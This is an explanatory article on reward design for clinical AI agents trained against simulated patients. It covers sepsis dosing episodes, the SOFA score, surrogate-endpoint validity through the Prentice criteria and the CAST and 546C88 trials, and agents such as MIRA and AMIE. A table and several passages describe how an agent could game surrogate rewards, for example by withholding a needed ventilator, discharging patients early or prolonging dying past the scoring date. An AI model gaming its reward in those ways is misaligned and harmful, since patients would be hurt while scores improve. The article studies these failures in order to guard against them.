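# Simulated patient outcomes as rewards for training clinical AI

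## How an agent learns from a simulated patient's outcome

A clinical AI agent is a program that makes a series of decisions about one patient, such as which drug to give and at what dose, which question to ask, which test to order, and when to call for emergency care. One way to train it is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, receives a numerical score for what followed, and adjusts how it makes decisions to score higher later. When the patient is simulated, a second program computes what happens after each decision, and the score is based on that result.

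Most medical machine learning models instead learn from labelled records to predict, for example, which patients will deteriorate. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare, contrasts predicting what will happen with deciding what to do about it. Deciding what to do is harder to learn, because a dose at noon changes the choices available at four o'clock, and the result that matters may arrive days later.

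### The training loop

At each step the agent receives the patient's state, which is the available information about the patient, such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far. The agent picks an action, for example a dose of a drug. The simulated patient then moves to a new state, and the training program gives the agent a reward, which is a single number and can be zero. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a given state, and training changes that rule. An episode is one complete course of care, from the first decision to the outcome.

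The agent never has complete information about the patient. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) give their agent 38 measurements and background facts at each step and treat the patient's real condition as hidden. A neural network compresses the history of measurements and treatments into a summary, which the policy uses to choose treatments.

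Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards in an episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma):

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

When $\gamma = 1$, a reward on the last day counts as much as one in the first hour. The return depends almost entirely on the next reward when $\gamma$ is near 0. The best policy has the highest average return over many episodes.

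### Three steps of septic shock

Septic shock is dangerously low blood pressure caused by an infection. Doctors track it partly through mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The usual estimate is the lower cuff reading plus a third of the gap between the two readings, so 90 over 42 gives a MAP of 58. A healthy adult's MAP is near 90.

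Doctors also measure lactate, a molecule that cells release as they use energy and that builds up in the blood when circulation fails to supply the tissues. They read a fall in lactate as a sign of better blood flow, though *Lactate Clearance as a Prognostic Marker in Severe Trauma* points out that stress hormones and disturbed cell metabolism also affect it. MAP and lactate are both part of the Sepsis-3 definition of septic shock, which Su, Ma and colleagues (2026) use to select patients in *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index*. Under this definition, the patient has an infection with worsening organ function and, despite adequate fluids, has lactate over 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and needs a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels) to keep MAP at 65 or above.

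The episode below is invented but follows Sun and Tang's rules. Every four hours, the agent chooses one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor. It receives 100 points if the patient survives and none otherwise. The lactate values are realistic. *Review of the Predictive Value of Biomarkers in Sepsis Mortality* cites a study of 1,060 patients with septic shock in which the median lactate at six hours was 2.5 mmol/L in survivors and 4.6 mmol/L in those who died.

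| Hour | MAP (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Choice for the next four hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 4.6 | 1 to 2 litres of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4 | 61 | 4.1 | Under half a litre of fluid, vasopressor at 0.08 to 0.20 µg/kg/min | 0 |
| 8 | 68 | 3.2 | No fluid, same vasopressor level | 100 |
| 12 | 72 | 2.5 | Episode ends, patient survives | |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 100 = 98.01. If the patient had died, the return would have been 0.

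Discounting barely matters over three steps, but its effect grows with the number of steps. Sun and Tang's records run to 80 hours, or 20 four-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survival reward of 100 points at the end of the twentieth step is worth about 83 at the start. If the same 80 hours were divided into one-hour steps, it would be worth about 45, even though the patient's outcome is the same. Sun and Tang use a factor of 0.99 while the policy learns and 1 when they evaluate it, so in evaluation a survivor counts for the full 100 however long the episode.

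Only the last step earned anything, so training needs some way to credit the fluids at hour 0. One family of methods, Q-learning, estimates the return that follows from each action in each state. The estimate for an action is its immediate reward plus 0.99 times the estimate for the best action in the next state. In the example the choice at hour 8 comes out at 100, the choice at hour 4 at 99 and the choice at hour 0 at 98.01, so the value of survival passes back down the chain. (A real patient's course is uncertain, and the estimates are then averages over many patients.)

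Language models more often learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same case several times and compares the results. If the simulated patient survives three of four runs, each three steps long, the returns are 98.01 for those three and 0 for the fourth, with a mean of about 73.5. Training then makes the choices in the three successful runs more likely and those in the fatal run less likely, in proportion to how far each run's return is from the mean. Murphy and Saenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* that a successful run may contain both useful and wasted steps, which all receive the same credit from the final score.

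Designers can also give rewards before the final outcome. Perera and colleagues describe the common arrangement as short-term rewards for changes in a severity score and a long-term reward for survival or recovery. Suppose the example added one point for every mmol/L by which lactate fell. The three steps would add 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, for a total of 2.08 after discounting, which is small compared with the 98 for survival. But designers choose the size of the survival reward. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses +1 for survival and −1 for death. If the lactate points were added to that scale, a patient whose lactate fell in the same way but who died at hour 12 would have a return of about +1.10, so the death would count as a modest success in training.

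### The SOFA score

The severity score in most sepsis rewards is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It scores each of six systems (lungs, blood clotting, circulation, liver, kidneys and brain) from 0 to 4, for a total between 0 and 24, where higher is worse. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, note that its inventors meant it to describe organ failure, not to predict death, although death is more common at higher scores.

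An agent rewarded on SOFA can change the circulation score directly by what it prescribes. In the original version of SOFA, which *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure* tabulates, a MAP below 70 earns one point, and two, three or four points depend on how much blood-pressure-raising drug (vasopressor) the patient is getting. At hour 4 in the example, with MAP at 61 and no vasopressor, the patient scores 1. Starting the vasopressor raises the circulation score to at least 2, even though the blood pressure improves. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that the SOFA score used in its own reward depends on the treatment as well as on the patient.

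*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (2025) updated SOFA with new thresholds and modern forms of organ support, so a reward defined as "change in SOFA" now has to specify the version. Lobo and colleagues recommend that researchers calculate both versions for a while, because the update may not fit older datasets and risk models.

### Dosing policies and language-model agents

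The agent in the example maps a row of measurements to one of 25 dose combinations. Much of the work on sepsis has this form, and Sun and Tang trace its usual four-hour time step to the AI Clinician, a dosing policy published in 2018.

For a language-model agent, the state is the text of the conversation so far, plus any chart or test result, and an action is a message to the patient, a test order or a written plan. Murphy and Saenz built three small tasks of this sort: deciding on a medication refill, working up an acute complaint, and adjusting a dose. The agent starts with an incomplete case, receives a small penalty for every finding it requests, and then commits to a clinical action. A fixed formula scores that action against the patient's hidden condition. The tasks are simple enough that the authors can calculate the best possible sequence of questions and compare the agent's choices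 with it.

The simulated sepsis patient responds to the drug, but a simulated patient in a consultation usually only answers questions, so "outcome" often means something different for agents trained on consultations. Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) state in *ResidencyRL* that the simulator in this Google DeepMind training method does not model how a prescribed treatment affects the body. Instead, a second language model grades the diagnosis and plan against the case file, and that grade is used in place of the patient's outcome.

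One system can combine the two approaches. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated sepsis patient on 20,092 intensive-care stays and connected a language model to it. Their system, SepsisAgent, proposes several combinations of fluid and vasopressor, gets a predicted response for each, and then chooses one. Access to the simulator did not reliably help language models that had not been trained to use it. By one estimate of how well their choices would do, OpenAI's o3 improved from 8.32 to 8.78, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 8.17 to 4.05. Wu, Yan and colleagues argue that an untrained model can misread the predictions and choose a treatment that helps in the short term but does harm later. So they also trained SepsisAgent in the simulator, with a reward that combined survival, changes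 in SOFA and lactate, and a penalty for breaking sepsis guidelines.

### Why the learning happens away from patients

An agent that learns by trial and error finds out which courses of treatment are bad by trying some of them. Even the three-step episode above allows 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 courses. Sun and Tang call exploring new treatments in healthcare infeasible.

An agent can avoid this problem by learning from old records, which researchers call offline reinforcement learning. But a record contains only what happened after the dose the patient actually got. Sun and Tang therefore bar their policy from choosing any dose that clinicians would rarely have given to a similar patient, since the data contain almost no evidence of its effects.

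A simulator predicts an outcome for every dose, including doses no patient received. This makes trial and error possible again, but it means relying on the simulator's predictions. Wu and colleagues' simulator learned from the same sort of records, so its predictions for unusual doses rest on the same limited evidence.

Testing calls for similar caution. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to conduct a first psychiatric interview. To test it with people, they had 32 psychiatrists play the patients, partly so that no real patient would meet an unvalidated system.

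### Three uses of an outcome

A project can use a simulated patient's outcome in three ways. The outcome can be the training reward, the number used to update the policy. It can be a check during training, when developers score saved versions of the agent on cases outside the training set to decide which version to keep or when to stop. It can also be the success criterion by which someone judges the finished system. The same measurement can serve all three purposes, but then a high final score proves little. Liévin and colleagues say that ResidencyRL's results on its own training rubric mainly show that the agent learned to optimize its reward, and they treat tests on outside cases as their main evidence.

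Murphy and Saenz separate the rewards they use for training from the score they use for evaluation. Some of the training rewards include a bonus for questions that narrow down the patient's condition, but every agent is scored by the same formula, without the bonus. Their work also shows that choosing a saved version of an agent by its outcomes can be unreliable. For one training method, they report the version saved at step 40, which they chose because it did well with high-risk patients in held-out cases. That advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The held-out set for that task contained two high-risk patients, so a single case could change the result substantially.

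In Wu and colleagues' study, training raised SepsisAgent's agreement with sepsis guidelines from 78% to 98%, as expected, because the reward penalized guideline violations. The fall in extreme under- and overdosing from 2.75% to 0.22% is better evidence, because they never trained the agent on that measure. Schmidgall and colleagues went further by using different judges for training and evaluation. They trained their agent on a language model's grades, then had 15 psychiatrists score the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. The psychiatrists rated the trained agent above its untrained base model in 46 of 60 matched pairs, but found the recommended treatment comprehensive and appropriate in only 46.7% of the trained agent's interviews.

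Safe doses and good transcripts don't establish that a patient will get better, and measurements closer to that outcome are not equally informative. Among the 204 patients with septic shock in Su and colleagues' study, mean MAP at diagnosis was 81 in those who lived 28 days and 78 in those who died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mean lactate was 2.2 in survivors and 4.6 in non-survivors. But an agent that lowers lactate won't necessarily save lives, and neither will one that raises blood pressure. Someone therefore has to decide which outcome to reward before anyone builds the simulator or picks the algorithm.

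## Choosing which outcome to reward

Researchers who run intensive care trials face the same choice and make it in many different ways. Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*, found 294 separate outcomes in 58 trials, excluding deaths, quality of life and safety. Most outcomes a designer could reward fall into nine groups, which compare roughly as follows for a hospital patient.

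| Outcome | When it is known | How often it occurs | How far treatment moves it | Can a simulated patient produce it? | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death by a fixed date | On that date, often day 28 | Common in septic shock, rare in most other care | Usually little | As a probability estimated from records | Prolong dying until the date has passed |
| Days alive without organ support | Often day 28 | Every patient has a count | Usually little, sometimes more than death | Only with rules for when clinicians start and stop support | Withhold a ventilator the patient needs |
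| Symptoms and function | Hours to months | Every patient who can answer | Strongly for pain, less for disability | A language model can report them, but its answers may not depend on the treatment | Ask leading questions |
| Vital signs | Minutes | Every patient, many times a day | Strongly | Yes, from equations or from records | Raise the dose until the number looks right |
| Laboratory values | Minutes to days | Every patient who has the test | Often strongly | Yes for some, such as glucose | Correct the number and leave the cause |
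| Cure of infection | Days to weeks | Most patients with common infections | Strongly, if the drug suits the germ | Only with a model of germ, drug and immune response | Skip the follow-up culture |
| Adverse events | At any time | Each kind is usually rare | Up or down, depending on the drug | Only the harms its designer built in | Order fewer tests, so that fewer harms come to light |
| Length of stay | At discharge or death | Every admitted patient | Moderately; free beds and home care matter too | Only with a rule for discharge | Discharge patients too early |
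| Agreement with guidelines | At once | Every decision a guideline covers | Completely, since it scores the treatment itself | It needs no response from the patient | List every recommended step, whether or not it suits the patient |

The outcomes that matter most to patients tend to be rare or take a long time to appear, but measures that are available sooner tend to be easy to improve without helping patients. Agreement with guidelines is the extreme case, because the score doesn't depend on what happens to the patient, or even on whether the patient survives.

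Small differences in how an outcome is defined can change what an agent learns. Verghis and colleagues found that some trials reported length of stay for all patients and others for survivors only. If a reward favours short stays and counts all patients, one who dies on day 2 scores better than one who goes home on day 10. Counting only survivors leaves the death out of the score altogether. Days alive without organ support avoids both problems, usually by giving zero to anyone who dies.

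Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define an outcome by what to measure, whether to use the value or its change, how to summarise it across patients, and when to measure it. A reward needs the same parts. One of their examples is the average change in daytime systolic blood pressure from baseline to two months after the trial assigned treatment. "Lactate" is not yet a reward because it specifies only what to measure. "The fall in lactate between hour 0 and hour 6" is nearly one, lacking only a way to summarise the result across patients.

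### When a surrogate can replace patient benefit

Patient benefit means a change in how someone feels, functions or survives. A surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure or lactate, is a measurement used in place of that benefit. Some outcomes fall between the two. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) classes exercise tolerance as an intermediate endpoint, because being able to walk further matters to patients even if they don't live longer.

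A treatment can improve one outcome that matters to patients while worsening another. In *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, the biostatistician David DeMets describes a trial of the heart-failure drug vesnarinone at 120 mg, a dose that improved exercise tolerance and symptoms. The investigators stopped the 120 mg part of the trial early, after 16 deaths on the drug and 6 on placebo.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate qualifies if a trial that finds no effect of treatment on the surrogate can validly conclude that there is no effect on the true outcome. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $T$ for the true outcome, such as death. Two conditions do most of the work:

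$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S) \qquad \text{(capture)}$$

$$P(T \mid S) \neq P(T) \qquad \text{(prediction)}$$

The prediction condition means that the surrogate carries information about who will die. The capture condition is much harder to meet. It means that once you know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells you nothing more about the risk of death. If lactate met it, then among patients in a trial whose lactate had followed the same course, those on a vasopressor would die at the same rate as those on placebo. (Prentice's own version concerns the death rate at each moment, given the surrogate's history up to then.)

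A surrogate with only two values, good and bad, shows why capture matters. Average the risk of death over the two values in each treatment group, subtract, and the capture condition reduces the result to a product:

$$\text{effect on death} = \big[P(\text{death} \mid \text{good}) - P(\text{death} \mid \text{bad})\big] \times \big[P(\text{good} \mid \text{treated}) - P(\text{good} \mid \text{untreated})\big]$$

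If treatment doesn't change the surrogate, the second bracket is zero, so treatment has no effect on death. If treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with the good value die less often, deaths must fall. A designer who rewards a surrogate assumes that improving it will reduce deaths. For surrogates with many values, Prentice needed a further condition, because a treatment could shift patients between levels in ways whose effects on death cancel out.

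Showing that a treatment has no remaining effect once the surrogate is accounted for is very hard, and a small trial that fails to find one is weak evidence that none exists. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, consider the Prentice criteria conceptually important but think they have not led to convincing claims that any surrogate works. The criteria are more useful for showing how a surrogate fails.

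### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. By the 1980s, many studies had linked these beats to sudden death, and drugs were available to suppress them. Mike Lauer, a cardiologist and deputy director at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), recalls in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018) that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions on this reasoning. Many thought a placebo-controlled trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed obvious.

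The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) describes 2,309 patients who entered a trial period on up to three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra heartbeats in 1,727 of them, and the trial then randomly assigned only those patients to either that drug or a placebo. Judged by the surrogate outcome, suppression of extra beats, the drugs had therefore already succeeded in everyone the trial compared.

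Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 assigned to placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, summarised in Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died.

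The prediction condition held, since people with more extra beats died more often, but the capture condition failed. If the drugs had affected deaths only by suppressing extra beats, the treated group should have done at least as well as the placebo group, with no more than about 22 deaths among its 730 people. There were 56, so roughly 34 people died through some other effect of the drugs. The investigators could not identify the mechanism.

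An agent rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe encainide. Penalties for common complications would not have stopped it, because the drug's harm showed up only in deaths. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal repeat heart attacks were about equally frequent in the drug and placebo groups.

A simulator can completely hide this kind of failure. If it computes the risk of death from the patient's current measurements, and drugs act only by changing those measurements, then the measurements capture the whole effect of treatment by construction. A simulator built this way from 1980s patient records, with extra heartbeats among its measurements and no separate harm from the drugs, would have predicted that encainide saves lives, and more runs would not have revealed the error. Evidence that a surrogate is valid has to come from trials in real patients.

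### Correlation across patients and across trials

The previous section's comparison of lactate in survivors and non-survivors shows a correlation across patients, which helps a doctor judge who is in danger. For lactate to be a useful reward, treatments that lower it more should also prevent more deaths. Testing this takes a set of randomised trials, not a single group of patients. Each trial gives one estimate of the effect on the surrogate (lactate) and one of the effect on the true outcome (death). If the two estimates rise and fall together across trials, a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. Statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy and measure it with $R^2$, the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for.

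Buyse and colleagues give an example from breast cancer in which the two correlations differ sharply. If a patient has drug treatment before surgery and the surgeon then finds no remaining tumour, doctors call this a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.03, so a treatment's effect on the response rate was almost no help in predicting its effect on relapse or death.

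Buyse and colleagues offer several explanations for why a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on survival, and all of them apply to agents in intensive care. The treatment can affect survival directly, bypassing the surrogate, as in CAST. A third factor can also affect both the surrogate and survival. For example, a patient with a milder infection tends to have lower lactate and to survive, so the two correlate even if lowering lactate does nothing. Finally, doctors may respond to poor surrogate results by treating those patients more aggressively. If that works, the first treatment's effect on the surrogate no longer shows up in survival. An agent that reads lactate every four hours and changes the dose is also responding to the surrogate in this way.

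Treatment effects on some surrogate outcomes closely track effects on survival. Buyse and colleagues analyzed eight trials of drugs that target HER2, a growth-promoting protein, in early breast cancer with high levels of it. They found an $R^2$ of 0.85 between effects on disease-free survival and effects on overall survival. Such relationships can weaken over time. For advanced bowel cancer, the $R^2$ between effects on time without progression and effects on survival was 0.98 in ten older trials but 0.46 in a later analysis of 22, after more treatments had become available for patients whose cancer progressed.

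Weir and Taylor describe a practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that supports a prediction of benefit on the true outcome. It would suit evaluating an agent. If a policy lowers average lactate by less than the threshold, the improvement is not grounds for expecting fewer deaths. But estimating the threshold again requires a collection of trials.

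It's also unclear how far such evidence applies to an agent. DeMets warns that success with one drug does not guarantee success with the next drug in the same class. A learned policy may combine familiar drugs at doses and times that no trial has tested, which makes it more like a new treatment than a more skilful use of an old one.

### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the surrogates it accepts in a *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*. US law separates surrogates "known to predict clinical benefit", which can support traditional approval, from those "reasonably likely" to predict it, which can support only accelerated approval. These entries bear on rewards:

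| Condition | Surrogate | Type of approval |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Blood pressure | Traditional |
| Low blood pressure in distributive shock | Blood pressure | Traditional |
| Type 2 diabetes | Haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar | Traditional |
| Uncomplicated urinary infection | Urine culture at a set visit after treatment | Traditional |
| Lung tuberculosis | Sputum culture turning negative | Accelerated |
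| Breast cancer | Pathological complete response | Accelerated |

The adult lists do not include lactate or the SOFA score, the two measurements that sepsis researchers most often add to a survival reward.

When deciding whether to accept a surrogate outcome such as blood pressure, the FDA considers the disease, the patients, how the drug works and what other treatments are available. For high blood pressure, it accepts a fall in pressure whatever the drug's mechanism, and many drugs that lower pressure do prevent strokes and heart attacks. For distributive shock, the type that sepsis causes, its listing covers only drugs that act on adrenaline or vasopressin receptors. The limit matters because 546C88, a drug that blocks nitric oxide production, resolved shock in more patients with severe sepsis but raised mortality. An AI rewarded for raising blood pressure would get the same reward for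 the same rise, whichever drug it used, unless the designer added a similar limit.

Bone density is another example. In a trial DeMets reports, sodium fluoride raised spinal bone density by 35% in women with osteoporosis, but there were 72 fractures outside the spine on fluoride and 24 on placebo. The FDA now accepts bone density as a surrogate for osteoporosis in men, or osteoporosis caused by steroids, only after a drug has prevented spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The table also lists those fractures, which researchers detect by measuring vertebrae on scans, as a surrogate.

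The list is a better starting point than a guess, but being on it does not guarantee that a surrogate has trial-level support. Joshua Wallach and colleagues searched for analyses that compare treatment effects on each marker with effects on a clinical outcome, as Emory University explains. They found none for 22 of the 37 markers for chronic diseases other than cancer, according to FDAnews' *Biomarkers Supporting Drug Approvals Lack Strong Supporting Data, Study Says* (2024). Drug companies still rely heavily on surrogates. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* reports that for 61 of 105 uses of fast-tracked drugs with traditional approval, the main trials had only surrogates as primary outcomes. The FDA removes a surrogate from the list if later trials fail to confirm the benefit, so a designer who borrows one should check that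 it is still listed.

### The case for surrogates

The usual argument for surrogate outcomes is that they can be measured sooner. In the HER2 trials, about six years passed before 20% of patients had relapsed or died, and about 13 before 20% had died. A trial that uses disease-free survival could therefore produce results in about half the time.

A simulator can compute a patient's next 28 days in seconds, which weakens the argument that early outcomes make better rewards because they arrive sooner. But predictions usually get worse the further ahead they go, so a simulated lactate level at hour 6 may be more reliable than a simulated death on day 28.

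The stronger argument for rewarding surrogates in simulation is that they vary in every patient. The group method from the previous section runs the same case several times and learns from the differences. If a patient has a 3% risk of death, as on placebo in CAST, eight runs will all end in survival 78% of the time. If the reward is for survival alone and the runs are of equal length, they all get the same score and the agent learns nothing from them. At a 30% risk, this happens in only about 6% of groups. A surrogate such as lactate would differ between runs in nearly every group.

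Comparing two trained policies takes far more simulated patients if the outcome is death than if it is a surrogate such as lactate. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 28%, at the 5% significance level, requires about 8,100 patients under each policy. Detecting a drop of 0.3 mmol/L in average lactate requires about 700, if lactate has a standard deviation of 2. Surrogates also respond sooner to the decisions that affect them, so the agent divides credit among fewer steps.

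This is a reason to train on a surrogate when death gives too little signal, but it doesn't make the surrogate valid. The test of whether the training worked should still be death or another direct measure of benefit. A surrogate is safest where trials have tied it to patient benefit for the same kind of drug, and where the agent can only choose doses close to those in the trials.

Early measurements can also make a good treatment look harmful. DeMets describes a diabetes trial in which tight control of blood sugar at first seemed to worsen small defects in the retina's blood vessels. Longer follow-up showed clearly less vision loss with tight control. An agent rewarded on the early scans would have learned to abandon a treatment that worked.

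### What current agents are scored on

MIRA is another prominent language-model agent whose simulated patients, like those in the previous section, never respond to treatment. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues presented it in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in Nature in June 2026. According to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026), the researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases in a simulated department. MIRA could question a virtual patient, whose answers came from the documented history, and use 11 tools with over 85,000 possible actions, from blood tests to prescriptions and admission.

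MIRA's main score was how often its diagnosis matched the one in the record. It scored 87.8%, against 78.1% for a panel of physicians, according to Nature's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that specialists also checked the safety of recommendations without knowing whether they came from MIRA or a human. They found no dangerous drug interactions and no wrong doses for patients with poor kidney function. MIRA missed no patient who needed admission, though a small share of its recommendations departed from best practice.

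These are good tests of whether an agent can work up a case, and MIRA did well on them using models that newer ones have since surpassed. But they can't show whether the agent's treatment would have worked. If MIRA chose a different antibiotic from the hospital's, the patient's recorded temperatures would no longer apply, and the simulation couldn't compute new ones. A diagnosis score is also a flawed reward because an agent that spots a mistake in the patient's chart loses the point.

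AMIE, a Google system described in the same issue of Nature, manages patients over several visits, but it too was scored on its plans rather than on patient outcomes. Actors played the patients, and reviewers judged the plans against British clinical guidance. The Decoder reports that reviewers found AMIE's overall plan appropriate at the first visit in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for primary care physicians.

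Agreement with guidelines is useful for catching gross errors, and for many conditions the guidelines rest on trials that counted deaths. But this measure can be no better than the evidence behind the guidelines. An agent scored in 1988 on agreement with common practice would have scored well for prescribing encainide after a heart attack. Once doctors had absorbed the results of CAST, the same prescription would have counted as an error.

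## Blood pressure as a reward

The FDA accepts blood pressure as a surrogate endpoint for drugs that lower it in hypertension and drugs that raise it in distributive shock. A reward designer has to treat these as separate problems. In intensive care, blood pressure is usually too low, a catheter in an artery can measure it continuously, and the agent can change a dose within the hour. In long-term hypertension, it is too high, cuff readings arrive days or weeks apart, and the strokes and heart attacks that doctors want to prevent may be years away.

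### Scoring a few hours of pressure

A stay in intensive care produces a long series of MAP readings, which the designer has to turn into one number. Write $m_1, \dots, m_n$ for readings taken $\Delta$ hours apart. The simplest score is their average:

$$\text{mean MAP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i$$

Another is the share of readings between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $U$:

$$\text{time in range} = \frac{\text{number of readings with } L \le m_i \le U}{n}$$

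A designer who worries mainly about low pressure can add up how far it fell below 65 mmHg, and for how long:

$$\text{deficit below 65} = \Delta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ 65 - m_i)$$

The last option rewards only blood pressure that the patient maintains without vasopressors. The score is 1 if $m_i \ge 65$ and $v_i = 0$ at every reading in the final few hours, and 0 otherwise, where $v_i$ is the vasopressor dose at reading $i$.

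These definitions can disagree about who did better. Suppose two patients each have six hourly readings.

| | Patient A | Patient B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP readings (mmHg) | 58, 62, 66, 70, 72, 70 | 50, 60, 90, 95, 95, 90 | |
| Mean MAP | 66.3 | 80 | B |
| Time at or above 65 | 4 of 6 hours | 4 of 6 hours | Tie |
| Time between 65 and 75 | 4 of 6 hours | None | A |
| Deficit below 65 | 10 mmHg-hours | 20 mmHg-hours | A |

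B scores higher on mean MAP because its high readings later on offset the low ones at the start, but they don't make up for an organ's lack of blood in the first hour. The deficit avoids this problem, but it treats one hour at 45 as equal to 20 hours at 64, which few doctors would accept. Squaring each shortfall gives deep drops more weight (58 for A against 250 for B). Neither version limits treatment, since an agent that uses huge doses to raise every patient to 110 has a deficit of zero. Adding an upper limit to the target range would penalize those high readings.

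The table omits the vasopressor-free score because it can't be calculated from the readings alone. If B's jump from 60 to 90 came from a large vasopressor dose that was still running at hour six, B scores 0. This score rewards recovery instead of drug effect, but it is all or nothing and arrives late, so it shares some drawbacks with a survival reward.

Measurement error affects the scores differently. Suppose a patient's true MAP is exactly 65 throughout, and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. Mean MAP is still right on average, but the deficit comes out too high because low readings add to it and high readings don't subtract from it. The measured deficit grows by about 2 mmHg-hours every hour and reaches 12 after six hours, which is worse than patient A's. Errors can also be systematic. A pressure sensor fixed 10 cm too low reads roughly 7.5 mmHg too high, which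 would raise A's first reading from 58 to about 65.5, enough to pass. An agent trained on a simulated patient that returns the exact pressure never encounters these errors.

### The 546C88 trials

The drug 546C88, which blocks nitric oxide production, did well by the vasopressor-free definition but then raised the death rate. Nitric oxide is a gas that relaxes blood vessels, and the body makes too much of it in septic shock. *Arginine-Based Inhibitors of Nitric Oxide Synthase* (Víteček, Lojek and colleagues, 2012) reviews the earlier evidence. The drug reversed low blood pressure in septic dogs and improved survival in many animal experiments, though some found reduced blood flow or more deaths. In an early study of 32 patients with septic shock, it reduced or removed the need for noradrenaline, the standard vasopressor.

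The first large trial enrolled 312 patients, and Bakker and colleagues reported its main result in 2004. The main goal was resolution of shock at 72 hours, defined as a MAP of at least 70 without vasopressors or the study drug. Shock had resolved in 40% of patients on 546C88, compared with 24% on placebo. Survival at 28 days was similar in the two groups.

The same trial also measured blood flow. Watson, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, found that median MAP stayed at 70 or above in both groups, as the protocol intended. But throughout treatment, the patients on 546C88 had a lower cardiac index (the blood the heart pumps per minute, adjusted for body size), and less oxygen reached their tissues. The investigators saw no serious consequences at the time.

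Pressure can rise while flow falls because it depends on two things:

$$\text{MAP} - \text{CVP} = \text{cardiac output} \times \text{vascular resistance}$$

CVP is central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins as blood returns to the heart. Take a patient with a CVP of 8 whose heart pumps 7 litres a minute against a resistance of 8 units. MAP is 7 × 8 + 8 = 64. A drug now narrows the vessels, so resistance rises to 12, and the heart, pushing against it, manages only 5.5 litres a minute. MAP is 5.5 × 12 + 8 = 74. The monitor has gone from just below target to comfortably above it, and the tissues are getting 21% less blood. (The figures are invented, but Víteček and colleagues describe the same pattern in healthy volunteers, whose pressure and resistance rose on the drug as their cardiac output fell.)

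López, Lorente and colleagues (2004) reported the next trial in *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study*. In 124 intensive care units, 797 patients received the drug or placebo for up to 7 days, later extended to 14. Staff adjusted the dose to keep MAP between 70 and 90 while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. The main outcome this time was survival. By day 28, 259 of 439 patients on the drug had died (59%), compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%), or about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early.

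A larger share of the deaths on 546C88 were cardiovascular, and the extra adverse events included low cardiac output, heart failure and high blood pressure in the lungs. Deaths from multiple organ failure were less common on the drug, so a reward that counted only those deaths would have favoured it too.

The first trial was too small to reliably detect the harm. With about 156 patients in each group and a death rate near one half, the margin of error on the difference in deaths is about 11 percentage points either way, so "similar survival" was compatible with the ten-point increase in deaths seen later. A simulated patient fitted to those 312 records would have the same limitation.

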